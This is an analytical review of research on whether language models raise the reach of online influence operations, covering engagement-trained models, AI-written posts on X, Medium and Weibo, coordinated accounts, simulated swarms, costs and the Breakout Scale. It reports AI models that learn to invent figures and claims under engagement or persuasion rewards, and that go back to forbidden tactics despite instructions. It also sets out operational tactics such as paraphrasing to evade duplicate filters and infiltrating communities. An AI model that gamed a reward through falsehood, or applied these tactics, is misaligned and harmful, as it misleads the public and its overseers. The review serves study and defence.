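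El and Zou trained each model in two ways. In one, the model learned to reproduce the posts that most of the simulated users had preferred. In the other, it also learned to predict the users' comments, which might help it learn why they preferred a post. They then tested the trained models on 1,024 new articles.

Qwen with comments had the best result. Simulated users preferred its posts to the untrained model's 57.5% of the time, compared with 52.4% for Llama with comments. Qwen's win rate is 7.5 percentage points above a tie, which the paper's summary calls a 7.5% engagement boost, but this doesn't mean its posts would get 7.5% more likes. The simulated users had to like one post in each pair, so even small preferences could produce a high win rate. If every user found the same post very slightly better, it would win every comparison, even though the two might get almost the same number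 of likes in a real feed.

The same summary reports 188.6% more disinformation. The share of Qwen's posts containing disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, or from about 17 posts in 1,024 to 49. With the same method, Llama's share fell from 7.78% to 5.53%. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated users described only by age, sex, education, income and type of area.

| Model | Simulated users | Before training | Trained on winners | Trained on winners and comments |
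|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Biographies | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
| Llama | Biographies | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |
| Qwen | Demographic profiles | 2.70% | 2.38% | 4.79% |
| Llama | Demographic profiles | 5.86% | 4.39% | 5.66% |

The win rate rose in all eight cases, but disinformation rose in three and fell in five. For the users with biographies, El and Zou report an average increase in disinformation of 71%. That figure averages the percentage changes, so Qwen's large increases from a very low starting point dominate it. The average share of posts with disinformation rose only from 4.7% to 5.2%.

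Some of these changes may be noise. The untrained models' results differ by one or two percentage points between the two versions of the experiment, even though their instructions didn't mention the audience. The increase for Qwen with comments is the most convincing, because it appeared with both audiences.

"Disinformation" here also means only that GPT-4o found numbers or statistics in a post that were not in the article. In one example, the article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing and the trained model wrote 80. This check would miss an invented quotation and flag a correct figure from another source. Human annotators agreed with GPT-4o on 18 of 20 posts, but that sample is too small to validate a measure of such uncommon errors.

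El and Zou tested one of their models on people, but only in the sales task. Participants chose the trained Llama model's product description over the untrained model's in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, close to the 55.9% among simulated customers. This suggests that simulated preferences can carry over to people, at least for product descriptions, but it provides no direct evidence about likes or reposts. The result is also less certain than its p-value of 0.00016 implies, because the test assumes the 925 choices were independent, though they came from 38 people and 49 pairs of descriptions.

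### Whether training for engagement produces falsehood

A model can learn to make false statements without aiming to deceive anyone. If the reward depends only on people's reactions, training favours a false statement whenever it gets a better reaction than a true one. This is more likely when the audience can't check the statement. El and Zou's simulated users saw two posts without the article, so an invented figure could make a post seem more informative without being penalised. El and Zou note that real users can draw on outside knowledge and might penalise invented information.

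The Baidu study has the clearest evidence of this pressure. When Chen and colleagues removed the reward for faithfulness, the predicted click score rose from 11.38 to 12.79, while a measure of consistency with the item fell from 80 to 47. They attribute this to the model exploiting the reward model's biases. They didn't report a live test of the unfaithful headlines, so real users might not click on them more often.

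*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) found a larger effect when the reward was persuasion. The models played the prosecutor in historical trials from London's Old Bailey court and had to argue from a fixed list of evidence. A simulated juror reported how likely it was to convict, and the reward was the increase in that probability. With jurors who started out sceptical, 100 training steps raised the number of invented claims from about one per trial to more than six. Invented claims and logical arguments were both associated with larger changes in the juror's belief. The reward didn't distinguish between them, so training could reinforce whichever worked and was easier to find. The trained models also became worse at recognising their own inventions, which suggests that some were mistakes rather than deliberate lies.

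However, falsehood can also increase after training that doesn't reward engagement. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) reports that language models became less truthful after training on posts from Moltbook, a forum for AI agents. Training on the same amount of Reddit text had a similar effect. El and Zou trained their models on the models' own posts, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that they needed a control model trained on losing or randomly chosen posts. They didn't train one, so their results don't show how much of the change came from selecting winners.

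The evidence is more consistent for charged language than for invented facts. In El and Zou's election task, populist phrases such as "take back" or "the system is broken" became more common in all eight cases. With the biographical audience and comments, the share of campaign speeches containing them rose from 26.7% to 29.9% for Qwen and from 23.0% to 25.0% for Llama. In *Balancing Engagement and Polarization* (2025), news articles also became more polarised when a language model rewrote them to be more engaging, though the model was only prompted, not trained. A political influence operation may well want such language, so the change might be an improvement for its purposes.

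Developers who want engagement without falsehood have to train for accuracy too, because instructions alone don't reliably work. El and Zou instructed their models to stay faithful to the facts. Wei and colleagues gave their models a list of forbidden tactics, which helped at first, but the models soon went back to using them, even though their reasoning identified those tactics as off limits.

Penalties in the reward work better but reduce the gains. Wei and colleagues cut the use of forbidden tactics by more than half this way, but their models became only about a quarter more persuasive than before training, a much smaller gain than without the penalty. At Baidu, the model rewarded for faithfulness scored 80 on consistency, against 76 for the imitation model, and still raised real clicks. *LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait* (2026) takes a similar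 approach while the headline is being written, using one model to steer the wording towards engagement and another to steer it away from clickbait.

Another approach is to teach models why a text wins as well as which one wins. *Engaging Content, Not Clickbait* (Sudhir, 2026) proposes this for headlines, using data from 32,487 headline tests by the website Upworthy. In the related working paper, *Why it Works* (Wang, Sudhir and Zhou, 2025), language models suggest and test explanations that then guide the training. This could help a model learn principles that apply to new topics instead of copying the phrases that happened to win.

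An influence operation that doesn't care about accuracy could omit all these safeguards, but its posts might then drift from its own message as well as from the facts.

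## How AI-written posts fare with real users

Two large studies of existing posts found opposite results, but they covered different kinds of posts. On X, misleading posts made with AI got more reposts, likes and impressions than other misleading posts, though this result is mostly about pictures and videos. The other study looked at long articles on the blogging site Medium. Those that a detector classed as AI-written, whose authors had chosen to use a language model, got about half as many likes as the rest.

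### AI-made pictures and videos on X

*Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2025) studied 82,076 posts on X that users had flagged as misleading between January 2023 and January 2025. Each post had a Community Note, a correction written by users that X shows publicly once raters with different views find it helpful. The researchers had Google's language model Gemma 3 read the notes, not the posts, and counted a post as AI-generated if at least one note indicated this, which gave 6,024 posts (7.33%). To check the labels, three people picked the post more likely to be AI-generated from each of 100 pairs, and they agreed with the labels 92% of the time.

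The AI-generated posts averaged 2.8 million impressions, compared with 2.0 million for the others, but they also differed in topic and in who posted them. Drolsbach and colleagues therefore adjusted for the post's topic, sentiment, believability, harmfulness, media type and month, and for the author's followers, accounts followed, account age and verification. After these adjustments, AI-generated posts had 15.91% more reposts, 19.25% more likes and 12.28% more impressions. The standard errors imply a difference in reposts of roughly 11% to 21%.

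Dividing the adjusted reposts by the adjusted impressions leaves a difference of only about 3% in reposts per impression. In the unadjusted figures, AI-generated posts got 17% fewer reposts per impression. So the AI-generated posts got more reposts mainly because more people saw them, not because viewers were much more likely to repost them. But reposts also create impressions, so the data can't show which came first.

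Very little of this material tells us about language models:

| Media in the post | AI-generated | Other misleading posts |
|---|---|---|
| Picture | 54.17% | 43.10% |
| Video | 33.10% | 26.48% |
| Animated GIF | 0.10% | 0.26% |
| None | 12.63% | 30.16% |

Drolsbach and colleagues' result doesn't show that text from a language model spreads further. About 760 AI-generated posts had no media attached, though some of those linked to a picture or video elsewhere, and they give no separate estimate for posts without media. Where AI made the picture, a person may well have written the caption. Users can also spot a fake photograph more easily than a machine-written sentence, so the comparison group probably contains AI-written text that nobody noticed.

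The size of the difference is uncertain even for pictures. A post enters the data only if enough people see it for someone to write a note and others to rate it. If little-seen AI fakes are flagged less often than other little-seen falsehoods, widely seen posts will be overrepresented in the AI group. The opposite bias is possible if users recognise AI fakes and flag them early.

The adjustment for followers also looks weak, because the model appears to use raw follower counts rather than their logarithms. Its coefficients predict only about 0.3% more reposts for an account with 100,000 followers than for one with 10,000. The AI-generated posts came from accounts with fewer followers on average, so a better adjustment might increase the difference.

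The wide spread of AI-generated posts does not mean that people believed them. Gemma 3, which had been told that users had flagged all the posts, rated 77% of the AI-generated ones as hard to believe, compared with 62% of the others. Nearly 19% of the AI-generated posts were about entertainment, almost twice the share in the comparison group. Some people probably shared them as jokes or curiosities. That would help an operation that only wants attention, but not one that needs its audience to believe a false claim.

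### AI-written articles on Medium

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?*, studied only text. They trained a detector on human writing and the output of 12 language models, then applied it to about 1.17 million Medium articles from January 2022 to October 2024. The share classed as AI-written rose from about 2% to 37%. To compare engagement, they drew a random sample of 16,600 articles, half classed as AI-written.

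| Author's followers | Mean likes, AI / human | Difference | Mean comments, AI / human | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 | 49.48 / 79.39 | −38% | 3.18 / 5.68 | −44% |
| 1,000–5,000 | 111.50 / 191.61 | −42% | 5.11 / 9.09 | −44% |
| Over 5,000 | 126.94 / 211.92 | −40% | 5.56 / 8.25 | −33% |
| All | 69.15 / 127.59 | −46% | 4.16 / 7.38 | −44% |

Follower counts account for little of the gap, even though small accounts use AI the most. The gap within each follower-count group is almost as large as the overall gap.

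Authors who let a model write a whole article may differ from other authors in other ways, such as spending less time choosing the subject and promoting the result. Sun and colleagues don't compare articles by the same author, and they don't mention matching the articles by date. Nearly all the real AI text dates from after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, while the human-written articles go back to January of that year and have had longer to collect likes. The study also doesn't report how many people saw each article, so AI-written articles may have received fewer likes because readers disliked them or because fewer people saw them.

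Detector errors could make the gap look smaller or larger than it is. The detector wrongly flagged 1.82% of Medium articles known to be human-written. If it classes 30% of all articles as AI-written, humans actually wrote about 4% of that group. Random errors like these mix the two groups and slightly shrink the measured difference.

Errors that depend on writing quality are more troublesome. Sun and colleagues found that the detector associates AI with an objective, standardised style and people with a looser, more informal one. So it may flag a dull article written by a person and miss a lively one that a person rewrote from an AI draft.

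This could produce a gap even if AI assistance had no effect on likes. In an invented example, there are 100 human-written articles and 100 AI-assisted ones, and half of each group are dull and get 70 likes, while the other half are lively and get 130. Suppose the detector flags 90% of the dull AI-assisted articles and 30% of the lively AI-assisted ones, along with 3% of the dull human articles and 1% of the lively human ones. The flagged articles then average 85 likes and the rest 107, a gap of 20%. This detector wrongly flags only 2% of human articles, so the problem can occur even with a low false-positive rate. Still, even this rather extreme case produces less than half of the gap on Medium, so detector errors are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

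### AI help in small discussions

Møller, Romero and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media*, avoided both the detector and the authors' own choice by deciding at random who had access to AI. They put 680 Americans into groups of five on a purpose-built discussion site. Each group talked for ten minutes about cats and dogs, ten about the health benefits of oats and ten about universal basic income. Some groups had no AI. Everyone in the other groups had one of four tools based on GPT-4o:

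- a chat assistant beside the discussion;
- a conversation starter, which suggested ways into a thread;
- feedback on a draft comment;
- three ready-made replies, one agreeing, one neutral and one disagreeing.

All four tools made comments longer, and the chat assistant raised the average from 18.8 words to 28.6. The conversation starter also spread the comments more evenly among the group's members. Participants who had the chat assistant or the ready-made replies became more likely to say that AI would make them join online discussions.

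Dislikes increased with every AI tool, and participants with the chat assistant or the conversation starter found other people's comments less informative and lower in quality than the control group did. Many described the AI text as robotic, generic or impersonal. In the chat groups, only 13–16% of the final comments directly overlapped with the assistant's text, so copying can't account for all of the longer comments.

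Suspicion may explain part of the lower ratings. Participants with a tool knew that the site offered AI help and could guess that others had it too. They suspected 38–44% of the other users of using AI, while participants in the control groups suspected 14%. The followers of a covert account get no such hint, so they may judge the same text less harshly.

The experiment provides little evidence about reach, because the site had no reposts or follower network, and the participants were paid volunteers whose task was to engage. The nearest measure is whether a comment got a reply. Comments written with the conversation starter had about 35% higher odds of getting a reply than other comments in the same groups (p = 0.021), while the other three tools made no significant difference. But participants chose when to use the starter, and they may have chosen threads where replies were already more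 likely. Because four tools were tested, one result at this significance level could also be due to chance.

### Live tests of AI and human posts

The best test of uplift would be to randomly choose between an AI-written and a human-written version of each message, publish the chosen version from an account with real followers, and count how many people saw it. No one appears to have completed such an experiment on a useful scale, and in the closest one, the researchers paid for their audience.

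He, Huang and Meng, in *Do Consumers Respond Positively to ChatGPT-Aided Ads?*, had employees of a Chinese company write shampoo advertisements, some alone and some with ChatGPT running GPT-4, after assigning them at random to one method or the other. ChatGPT wrote a third set by itself from the same instructions. In June and July 2023, the researchers published 353 of these texts on Weibo without saying who had written them. The accounts were new and had almost no audience, so the researchers paid for about 48,000 impressions per post. (They also published 82 posts labelled as involving ChatGPT, which drew more responses.)

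All three kinds of unlabelled post got a response from about 0.25% of impressions. On average, ChatGPT's posts got 1.7 more responses than the employees' posts, which got about 120. The standard error gives a 95% confidence interval from about 5 fewer responses to 8 more (−4% to +7%). For the posts that employees wrote with ChatGPT, the interval is about −3% to +8%. These results rule out a 15% gain over the employees' own posts, which is about the size of the gains in Zhao and colleagues' simulations.

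He and colleagues measured responses by adding up likes, comments, reposts, new followers and every click on the text, picture, profile or shopping link. A change in reposts alone could easily disappear in that total. Their trial registration, Huang and Meng's *When Humans Encounter LLMs* (2023), also included the question of which kind of writer would "gain more traffic", but a matched exposure design like this one can't answer it.

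*AI versus Human Content Creation on Instagram* describes a much smaller test in which the platform decided who saw each post. An account with 770 followers alternated between 12 human-made and 12 AI-made posts about food, and the two kinds had similar reach, impressions and engagement. With so few posts, this is weak evidence that there is no difference. Even if the logarithm of reach had a standard deviation of only 0.3, the test could reliably detect only differences of about 40% or more. Each post also combined a caption with a picture, so the result isn't about text alone.

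These results are less favourable to AI than those of studies that ask people which posts they prefer. Consumers preferred GPT-4's posts to those of large companies in both *Generative AI outperforms humans in social media engagement* and Aldous and colleagues' survey. Unlike survey participants, Weibo users could scroll past a post without reading it.

August's trial on LinkedIn and X comes closer to the ideal design. Its posts go to existing followers, who don't know which ones involved AI, and random assignment balances the topics. But the trial is small, and August registered it almost five months after the start date listed in the registry, 25 September 2025, so there is less assurance that the researchers fixed their plans in advance.

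### What the AI text replaces

The largest randomised test, reported by Zhang, Sun and colleagues in *The Value of AI-Generated Metadata for UGC Platforms*, included 2,048,033 people who uploaded videos to a large Asian short-video platform over two weeks in August 2023. The platform offered about half of them an AI-written title, which they could edit or ignore. The offer raised the number of views that lasted at least seven seconds, or to the end of a shorter video, by 1.6%. This view count is closer to a measure of reach than any outcome in the Weibo or discussion experiments.

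Viewers hardly notice these titles, which appear in small type in a corner of the screen, but the recommender system uses them to predict what a video is about and who might like it. Before the experiment, only 61% of videos had a title, and the tool made a video 41.4% more likely to have one. Most of the benefit came from adding titles to videos that would otherwise have had none.

When producers would have written a title anyway, using the AI's title instead reduced views by an estimated 37.9%. AI drafts that producers heavily rewrote did better than titles written entirely by a human or by AI. These estimates are less secure than the 1.6% estimate, because nobody can observe what producers who accepted the AI title would otherwise have done. Producers who rewrite a title may also take more care over the video. A 38% loss seems very large for text that viewers barely see, but some loss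 makes sense because the producer knows what the video is for, while the model had only a few frames and any text in them to work from.

The same tool could therefore help or harm depending on what it replaced, which also explains much of the disagreement among the other studies. On X, the comparison group is all other misleading posts, including plain text and old photographs with false captions. An AI-made picture can show a striking event that never happened, so it may well attract more attention than those. On Medium, the comparison is with people who wrote their own articles, often for an audience they had spent years building. The study by He and colleagues compared ChatGPT with employees who could earn a bonus for good copy. None of these comparisons measures how much a foreign operator would gain by using AI instead of posting their own clumsy draft.

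Results also depend on the purpose of the text. Many Medium authors probably used AI to save time, and Møller and colleagues' participants used it to find something to say to four strangers. People who post AI-made fakes on X have more reason to choose ones that will attract attention, and users mainly flag the fakes that do. The Weibo researchers published ChatGPT's first answer without testing alternatives. At Baidu, selecting headlines by live clicks turned a loss into a gain, so results for ordinary AI text probably understate what an operator could achieve by testing many versions on real readers.

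All of this evidence also comes from older models. The Weibo and video experiments date from 2023, the Medium articles end in October 2024, and Møller and colleagues ran their discussions in January 2025. Today's models may have lost some of the stiffness that participants complained about, but readers have also had more time to learn what AI text sounds like.

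## What many coordinated accounts add

Better wording helps individual posts, but most influence operations run many accounts that follow a common plan while pretending to be strangers. These accounts could raise a message's reach by each posting it to their own followers, and by reacting to it early, which may lead a recommender system to show it to more people. They could also repeat a point in varied wording, so readers tire of it more slowly, or make an opinion look so common that real users feel safe sharing it. Language models make this cheaper because people no longer have to write the posts.

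### More starting points and early reactions

Suppose n accounts with f followers each publish the same message. If nobody follows two of them, the simple formula for spread gives

impressions = n × f / (1 − R)

where R is again the average number of further sharers that each sharer triggers. Adding accounts multiplies the starting audience but leaves R unchanged. So 400 accounts with 30 followers each do no better than one account with 12,000 followers. At an R of 0.23, both get about 15,600 impressions. The network does worse if its accounts have followers in common, and much worse if they mainly follow one another, because a post shown to a fake account reaches nobody.

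Fake accounts therefore need real followers. *Quantifying the Vulnerabilities of the Online Public Square to Adversarial Manipulation Tactics* (Truong, Lou and colleagues, 2019) simulated how such accounts spread low-quality posts through a real follower network. Of the tactics compared, getting members of a community to follow the fake accounts (infiltration) was the most likely to make those posts go viral. This fits the 2016 Russian operation, in which a few accounts supplied most of the content people saw.

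An account without followers can still reach people by replying to someone who has followers. In July 2025 NBC News reported on a network of at least 400 X accounts that the security company Alethea had been tracking. The accounts used AI to answer conservatives' posts with praise for members of the Trump administration. The accounts NBC examined typically had a few dozen followers, and their posts rarely got many views.

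The value of early reactions is harder to estimate. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) describes how conventional networks of fake accounts inflate engagement so that ranking algorithms make a post more visible. How well this works depends on the algorithm, and X doesn't explain how much weight its algorithm gives early reactions. A hundred likes from accounts with no history may do little to help predict what a particular user will do. Who reacts may also matter more than how often, as *Attentional DoS* found for repeated reposts. Nobody appears to have published a controlled test of how many impressions a given number of fake likes produces.

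### Repetition in varied wording

Operators have long posted the same text from many accounts, a tactic known as copypasta. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* (Dash, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared this tactic with AI paraphrasing. The researchers collected copied texts from two American disinformation campaigns of 2020, #StopTheSteal about the presidential election and #Plandemic about Covid-19, and used GPT-3.5 to reword them. The paraphrases had a 44% more varied vocabulary and kept nearly the same meaning.

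In the experiment, 1,200 Americans read a set of ten posts about each campaign. About a third of them saw sets with seven identical posts, another third saw seven paraphrases of one message, and a control group saw no repeated message. Participants then rated how true the campaign's claims were, how widely other people agreed, and how likely they were to share one of the posts. The table gives the differences between the groups, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

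| Outcome | Copies against control | Paraphrases against control | Paraphrases against copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in the exact claim | +0.01 (−0.15 to 0.16) | +0.13 (−0.02 to 0.29) | +0.11 (−0.02 to 0.24) |
| Perceived consensus | +1.20 (−0.28 to 2.68) | +1.73 (0.25 to 3.21) | +0.53 (−0.96 to 2.02) |
| Willingness to share | −0.19 (−0.30 to −0.08) | −0.06 (−0.17 to 0.06) | +0.08 (−0.01 to 0.18) |

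Only two of these differences are statistically significant. Paraphrases made people think that more people agreed with the campaign's broad claim, and copies made people less willing to share. Copies had a similar-sized effect on perceived agreement, so these results don't show that only paraphrasing creates an impression of consensus. The difference between the two effects could easily be due to chance, as could every other difference between paraphrases and copies in the table.

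Neither kind of repetition significantly changed belief across the whole sample. In an exploratory analysis, paraphrases raised belief in the exact claim more among Republicans than among Democrats, but the interval for that difference (0.005 to 0.603) barely excludes zero.

Sharing matters most for reach, and the paraphrases don't seem to have been more shareable in themselves than the copies. Half of the control group, which had seen no repetition, rated a paraphrase and the other half a copy. Taken together, the estimates imply that the control group was, if anything, slightly less willing to share the paraphrase. Paraphrasing probably helps by sparing readers the irritation of seeing the same text seven times. An abstract for a talk about the experiment, *AI-Paraphrasing Increases Perceptions of Social Consensus & Belief in False Information*, reported that paraphrases made people more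 willing to share than the control group was, but the published article doesn't find this.

Even so, if readers lose interest in paraphrases more slowly than in identical copies, the difference could add up, because a user who ignores one post may still share the next. Suppose one reader in 100 reposts the first message. If that rate halves with each identical copy, seven copies get about two reposts per 100 readers, whereas seven paraphrases get about five if the rate falls by only a tenth each time. These rates are invented, and the experiment measured willingness to share only a single post, but Dash and colleagues raise the same possibility. Paraphrases may also stay in the feed longer. X has announced in the past that it would suppress "similar or duplicate content", and a filter that looks for matching text is more likely to miss paraphrases than identical copies.

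The experiment had no group that read paraphrases written by people, so it can't show an uplift over a human team that varies its own wording. Dash and colleagues accept that such text might work just as well, but see AI's advantage as producing it at scale with few resources. The setting was also unusual. Most participants already rejected the claims, and the campaign filled seven posts out of ten. Both groups that saw repetition rated the posts' intent to persuade above 5 on a scale that ends at 6, so varied wording evidently didn't hide the campaign in this setting.

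### Comments that fake a majority

Fake agreement can also appear under someone else's post. Lu, Lim and Yin (2025), in *Understanding the Effects of Large Language Model (LLM)-driven Adversarial Social Influences*, showed 176 Americans political news stories with comments. The control group saw three human comments. A second group saw three human comments and three by bots running on GPT-4o, while a third saw three human comments, each with a bot's reply. The bots always called real stories fake and fake stories real.

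Both kinds of bot made participants worse at telling real news from fake. One measure, how much more often participants believed real stories than fake ones, fell by 0.61 standard deviations with bot comments and 0.73 with bot replies, a large drop for three short texts per story. The effect was strongest when a story conflicted with the participant's politics. In those cases, the bots may have given people a reason to believe what already suited them.

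Participants also became less willing to share real news, by 0.44 standard deviations with bot comments and 0.19 with bot replies, but no more willing to share fake news. If this holds outside the laboratory, an operation could use fake comments to limit the reach of an opponent's story, but the comments would do little to spread its own. The effect on the opponent's story might also be small. If the comments cut its repost probability by 10%, a typical cascade with an R of 0.23 would lose about 3% of its sharers.

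The study doesn't show how much of this came from AI. The groups with bots saw six comments or replies instead of three, and no group saw misleading comments written by people. The bots also supplied half of every thread, which would be difficult under a popular post with thousands of comments. Some of the statistical tests treat roughly 1,900 judgements as independent although they came from 176 people, so the effect of replies on sharing, the smaller of the two, is uncertain.

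Lu and colleagues didn't test any remedies. They propose labels on comments that appear to come from a language model, warnings when a story conflicts with the reader's politics, and education in analytical reasoning. Participants who did better on a test of analytical thinking judged the news more accurately, but the bots seemed to reduce their accuracy about as much as everyone else's.

### Four accounts against one

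Several accounts usually get more impressions than one, so when a real campaign succeeds, it is hard to know whether people responded to the apparent agreement or to seeing the message more often. *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence* (Usman and Williamson, 2026) separated the two with a matched exposure experiment on simulated users. In each trial, 12 simulated users spent six rounds discussing a platform policy question, such as whether to label AI content. From the second round on, each saw four ordinary posts and one campaign post per round. One account wrote all the campaign posts in one version and four accounts wrote them in the other, but the campaign got exactly 60 impressions in both.

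The simulated users rated their opinions from −3 to +3. With four small language models, four accounts moved opinion 0.057 points further than one account did (95% confidence interval −0.009 to 0.125). With three larger models, four accounts moved it 0.040 points less (−0.113 to 0.035). This comparison used half of the 448 trials, and the rest tested the effect of the feed itself. These results rule out a large average advantage in this setting, since even the top of the first interval is only an eighth of the gap between neighbouring answers. Results varied by model, and one of the larger models moved significantly less with four accounts than with one.

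Every feed contained only one campaign post per round, so the experiment did not test the most obvious way that many accounts could impress people, which is by agreeing with each other in the same feed. The four accounts also wrote their own versions of the argument, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of more accounts from the effect of varied wording. Simulated users also may not react to a crowd as people do.

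The experiment suggests that, per impression, four accounts persuade no better than one, but it wasn't designed to test whether four accounts would get more impressions on a real platform. Usman and Williamson point out that real coordinated campaigns can gain reach, aim different arguments at different groups, and place accounts where they link separate parts of a network, so they don't conclude that coordination is harmless.

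### Simulating a whole campaign

In the simulator *IO Factory*, a campaign has to win its own impressions. Each main run had 10,000 simulated civilians and 1,000 operators, whose hidden manager gave them private guidance. The campaign went through ten phases, from studying the population to evaluating the results. A matched run had the same civilians and rules but no operators. The researchers repeated each pair of runs 13 times and calculated the

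directional lift = change in opinion with operators − change without them

on a scale from 0 to 10, counting movement towards the campaign's goal as positive. The lift was 0.132 for support for eating insects, 0.130 for trust in Russia and 0.336 for a campaign to lower trust in public institutions. A run with 100,000 civilians and 10,000 operators tested only whether the software could handle that many.

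The researchers don't interpret these numbers as real persuasion, because the simulated civilians change their opinions by formula. When a civilian sees a post, a language model rates it, and the software multiplies seven factors to calculate how far the civilian's opinion moves. The factors include the post's rated persuasiveness, the civilian's trust in its source and an update rate that the researchers chose for each topic. Doubling that rate would probably have roughly doubled the lift. All three results have p-values below 0.001, which shows only that the simulator produces them consistently.

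Using a different language model could also change the result, because the models wrote the posts, chose the operators' actions and rated how persuasive the posts were. *Competing Influence in LLM Populations* (2026) notes that an AI-written campaign message doesn't always express the position that the campaign intended. This is difficult to check automatically. In Usman and Williamson's preliminary tests, two language models that classified the positions of simulated users' posts agreed on only 43.6% of them.

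IO Factory's contact figures come closer to measuring reach. About half of the civilians had some recorded interaction involving an operator, but there was one operator for every ten civilians. Matching that ratio on a platform with 100 million users would require ten million fake accounts.

The lift compares the campaign with no campaign at all, so it also does not isolate the uplift from AI or from coordination. The matched run would need operators who write without a language model to measure the uplift from AI, and the same operators working without a common plan to measure what coordination adds.

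### The cost of running many accounts

*A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) builds on the cost comparison in the 2023 forecast by Goldstein and colleagues, which Musser co-authored. Its model uses inputs such as wages and the share of usable drafts, and adds the cost to an operator when a developer detects misuse of its language model.

Musser estimated that a language model saves money if only about 25% of its output is usable, and that a highly reliable one could cut the cost of producing content by up to 70%. The simple cost comparison gives similar numbers. If people review four times as fast as they write and the model itself costs almost nothing, the saving is

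1 − 1/(4p)

where p is the usable share. The saving is zero at 25% and 72% at 90%.

Musser also found that a developer that monitors its customers can do little to raise an operator's costs when good open models are available. If a usable post costs 25 cents with a monitored model and 30 cents with one that anybody can download, monitoring can add no more than five cents per post before the operator switches. He thought it unlikely that even governments running many large operations would save money by training their own models for the purpose.

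Better models have done little to increase the saving in this calculation. Even if every draft is usable, the saving rises only from 72% to 75%, because the operator still pays the reviewer. It grows much more when operators trust a model enough to stop reviewing its drafts. Suppose each of 400 accounts posts ten times a day, and a person's time costs $1 per written post. Human writers would cost $4,000 a day and reviewers of AI drafts $1,000, while unreviewed AI posts, at less than a cent each, would cost under $40. But without review, the operator gives up control over what the accounts say. When Trump's supporters quarrelled over the Jeffrey Epstein files in July 2025, the accounts that Alethea was tracking began to contradict one another.

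Open models can now also run much more of an operation than the writing. IO Factory used Gemma 4, an open model from Google, to plan the campaign as well as write its posts. This strengthens Musser's point about monitoring, since an operator who loses access to a commercial model can move most of the work to an open one.

The calculation covers only the cost of text, but reaching an audience also costs money. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) reports on two survey experiments, which estimated that persuading a voter with a chatbot costs $48 to $75, compared with $100 for traditional methods. That saving of 25–52% is much smaller than the saving on text, presumably because a campaign still has to get voters to talk to the chatbot. The researchers also found that traditional methods currently scale better.

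### The argument about AI swarms

In *Science*, Schroeder and 21 colleagues argue that AI agents could make coordinated accounts far more effective. An agent is a language model that can plan and act by itself. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue shared goals in varied tones, and adapt to people's reactions in real time. A swarm needs little human oversight and can operate across several platforms.

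Their main worry is false consensus. People often treat the number of voices as evidence, but a crowd's judgement is informative only if its members judge independently. Older networks were detectable because they posted the same text on a rigid schedule. A swarm could pose as unconnected members of a community for months and then make a fringe opinion look common there. Dash and colleagues' experiment gives this some support, since paraphrased repetition raised perceived consensus. But they found no clear advantage over identical copies, and participants saw the posts in a single session, so the experiment provides little evidence about agents that build relationships over months.

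How much AI agents could add to an operation's reach depends largely on why earlier operations had so little. Schroeder and colleagues cite the Russian operation of 2016, whose audience was very concentrated, as an example of the limits of human-run campaigns that AI could help to overcome. Agents would remove the limit on staff time. But if the operation's problem was that few people wanted to follow most of its accounts, more agents would help only if they were better at winning followers. They might be, since an agent can hold thousands of patient conversations, but the evidence from simulations and short experiments doesn't settle the question.

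Schroeder and colleagues also expect swarms to learn quickly. With enough data on people's reactions, they write, a swarm could run millions of small tests and spread the winning versions "at machine speed". But getting enough data is difficult, especially for accounts that hardly anyone reads, which get few reactions however fast they write. If only 5% of posts get any reposts, the invented network of 400 accounts, posting 4,000 times a day, would need a week to detect a 15% rise in that share. Larger differences would show up sooner, and clicks or likes would provide more data than reposts.

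The *Science* article's predictions are conditional, and one of them would make swarms less effective. If AI-written posts flood social media, users and ranking algorithms may rely more on follower counts, verification badges and existing fame, which would shift attention towards celebrities, politicians and large brands. New fake accounts would find it harder to reach people, although an operation that already owned established accounts might benefit.

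The argument has drawn little published criticism. A post on a personal blog, *AI swarms and the myth of the online public square*, accepts that swarms are real but objects that the case against them assumes online discussion once reflected what people believed. That premise is doubtful, but the argument doesn't need it. Schroeder and colleagues explicitly reject an idealised picture of the past, and a swarm can worsen an impression of public opinion that is already distorted.

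Fully automated swarms may not be the main problem in the near future. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which examines Mali and Ethiopia, considers them plausible but expects mixed operations first, in which AI would supply volume and quick adaptation while people would supply cultural knowledge, credibility and judgement. Models have less training data in many African languages, which may hold back automated campaigns, though it also weakens moderation and fact-checking. The IO Factory researchers describe a similar arrangement, "cyborg propaganda", in which real people's accounts distribute centrally produced AI text. Real people already have followers, so this would avoid a swarm's main obstacle to reach, which is winning them.

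## What exposed operations show about reach

Much of the evidence about real operations comes from the companies whose models the operators used. When OpenAI or Anthropic bans an operation's accounts, it often publishes a report on who ran the operation, what the model wrote and how far the content spread. Most of these reports rate the spread on the Breakout Scale.

### The Breakout Scale

Ben Nimmo, an investigator of influence operations, published the Breakout Scale through the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, in 2020. An operation's rating depends on how many platforms and communities its content reached, and on whether the content then spread beyond social media.

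| Category | How far the content spread | What investigators need to find |
|---|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform | The operation's posts, with no sign of wider interest |
| Two | Several communities on one platform, or one community on several platforms | Copies on a second platform, or reactions from a second community |
| Three | Several communities on several platforms | Real users outside the starting community who pass it on, on more than one platform |
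| Four | Beyond social media, into established media | An article or broadcast that repeats the content |
| Five | Politicians, celebrities or other prominent people | A public statement or post that takes the content up |
| Six | A policy response or other concrete action, such as violence | A decision or event that they can trace to the operation |

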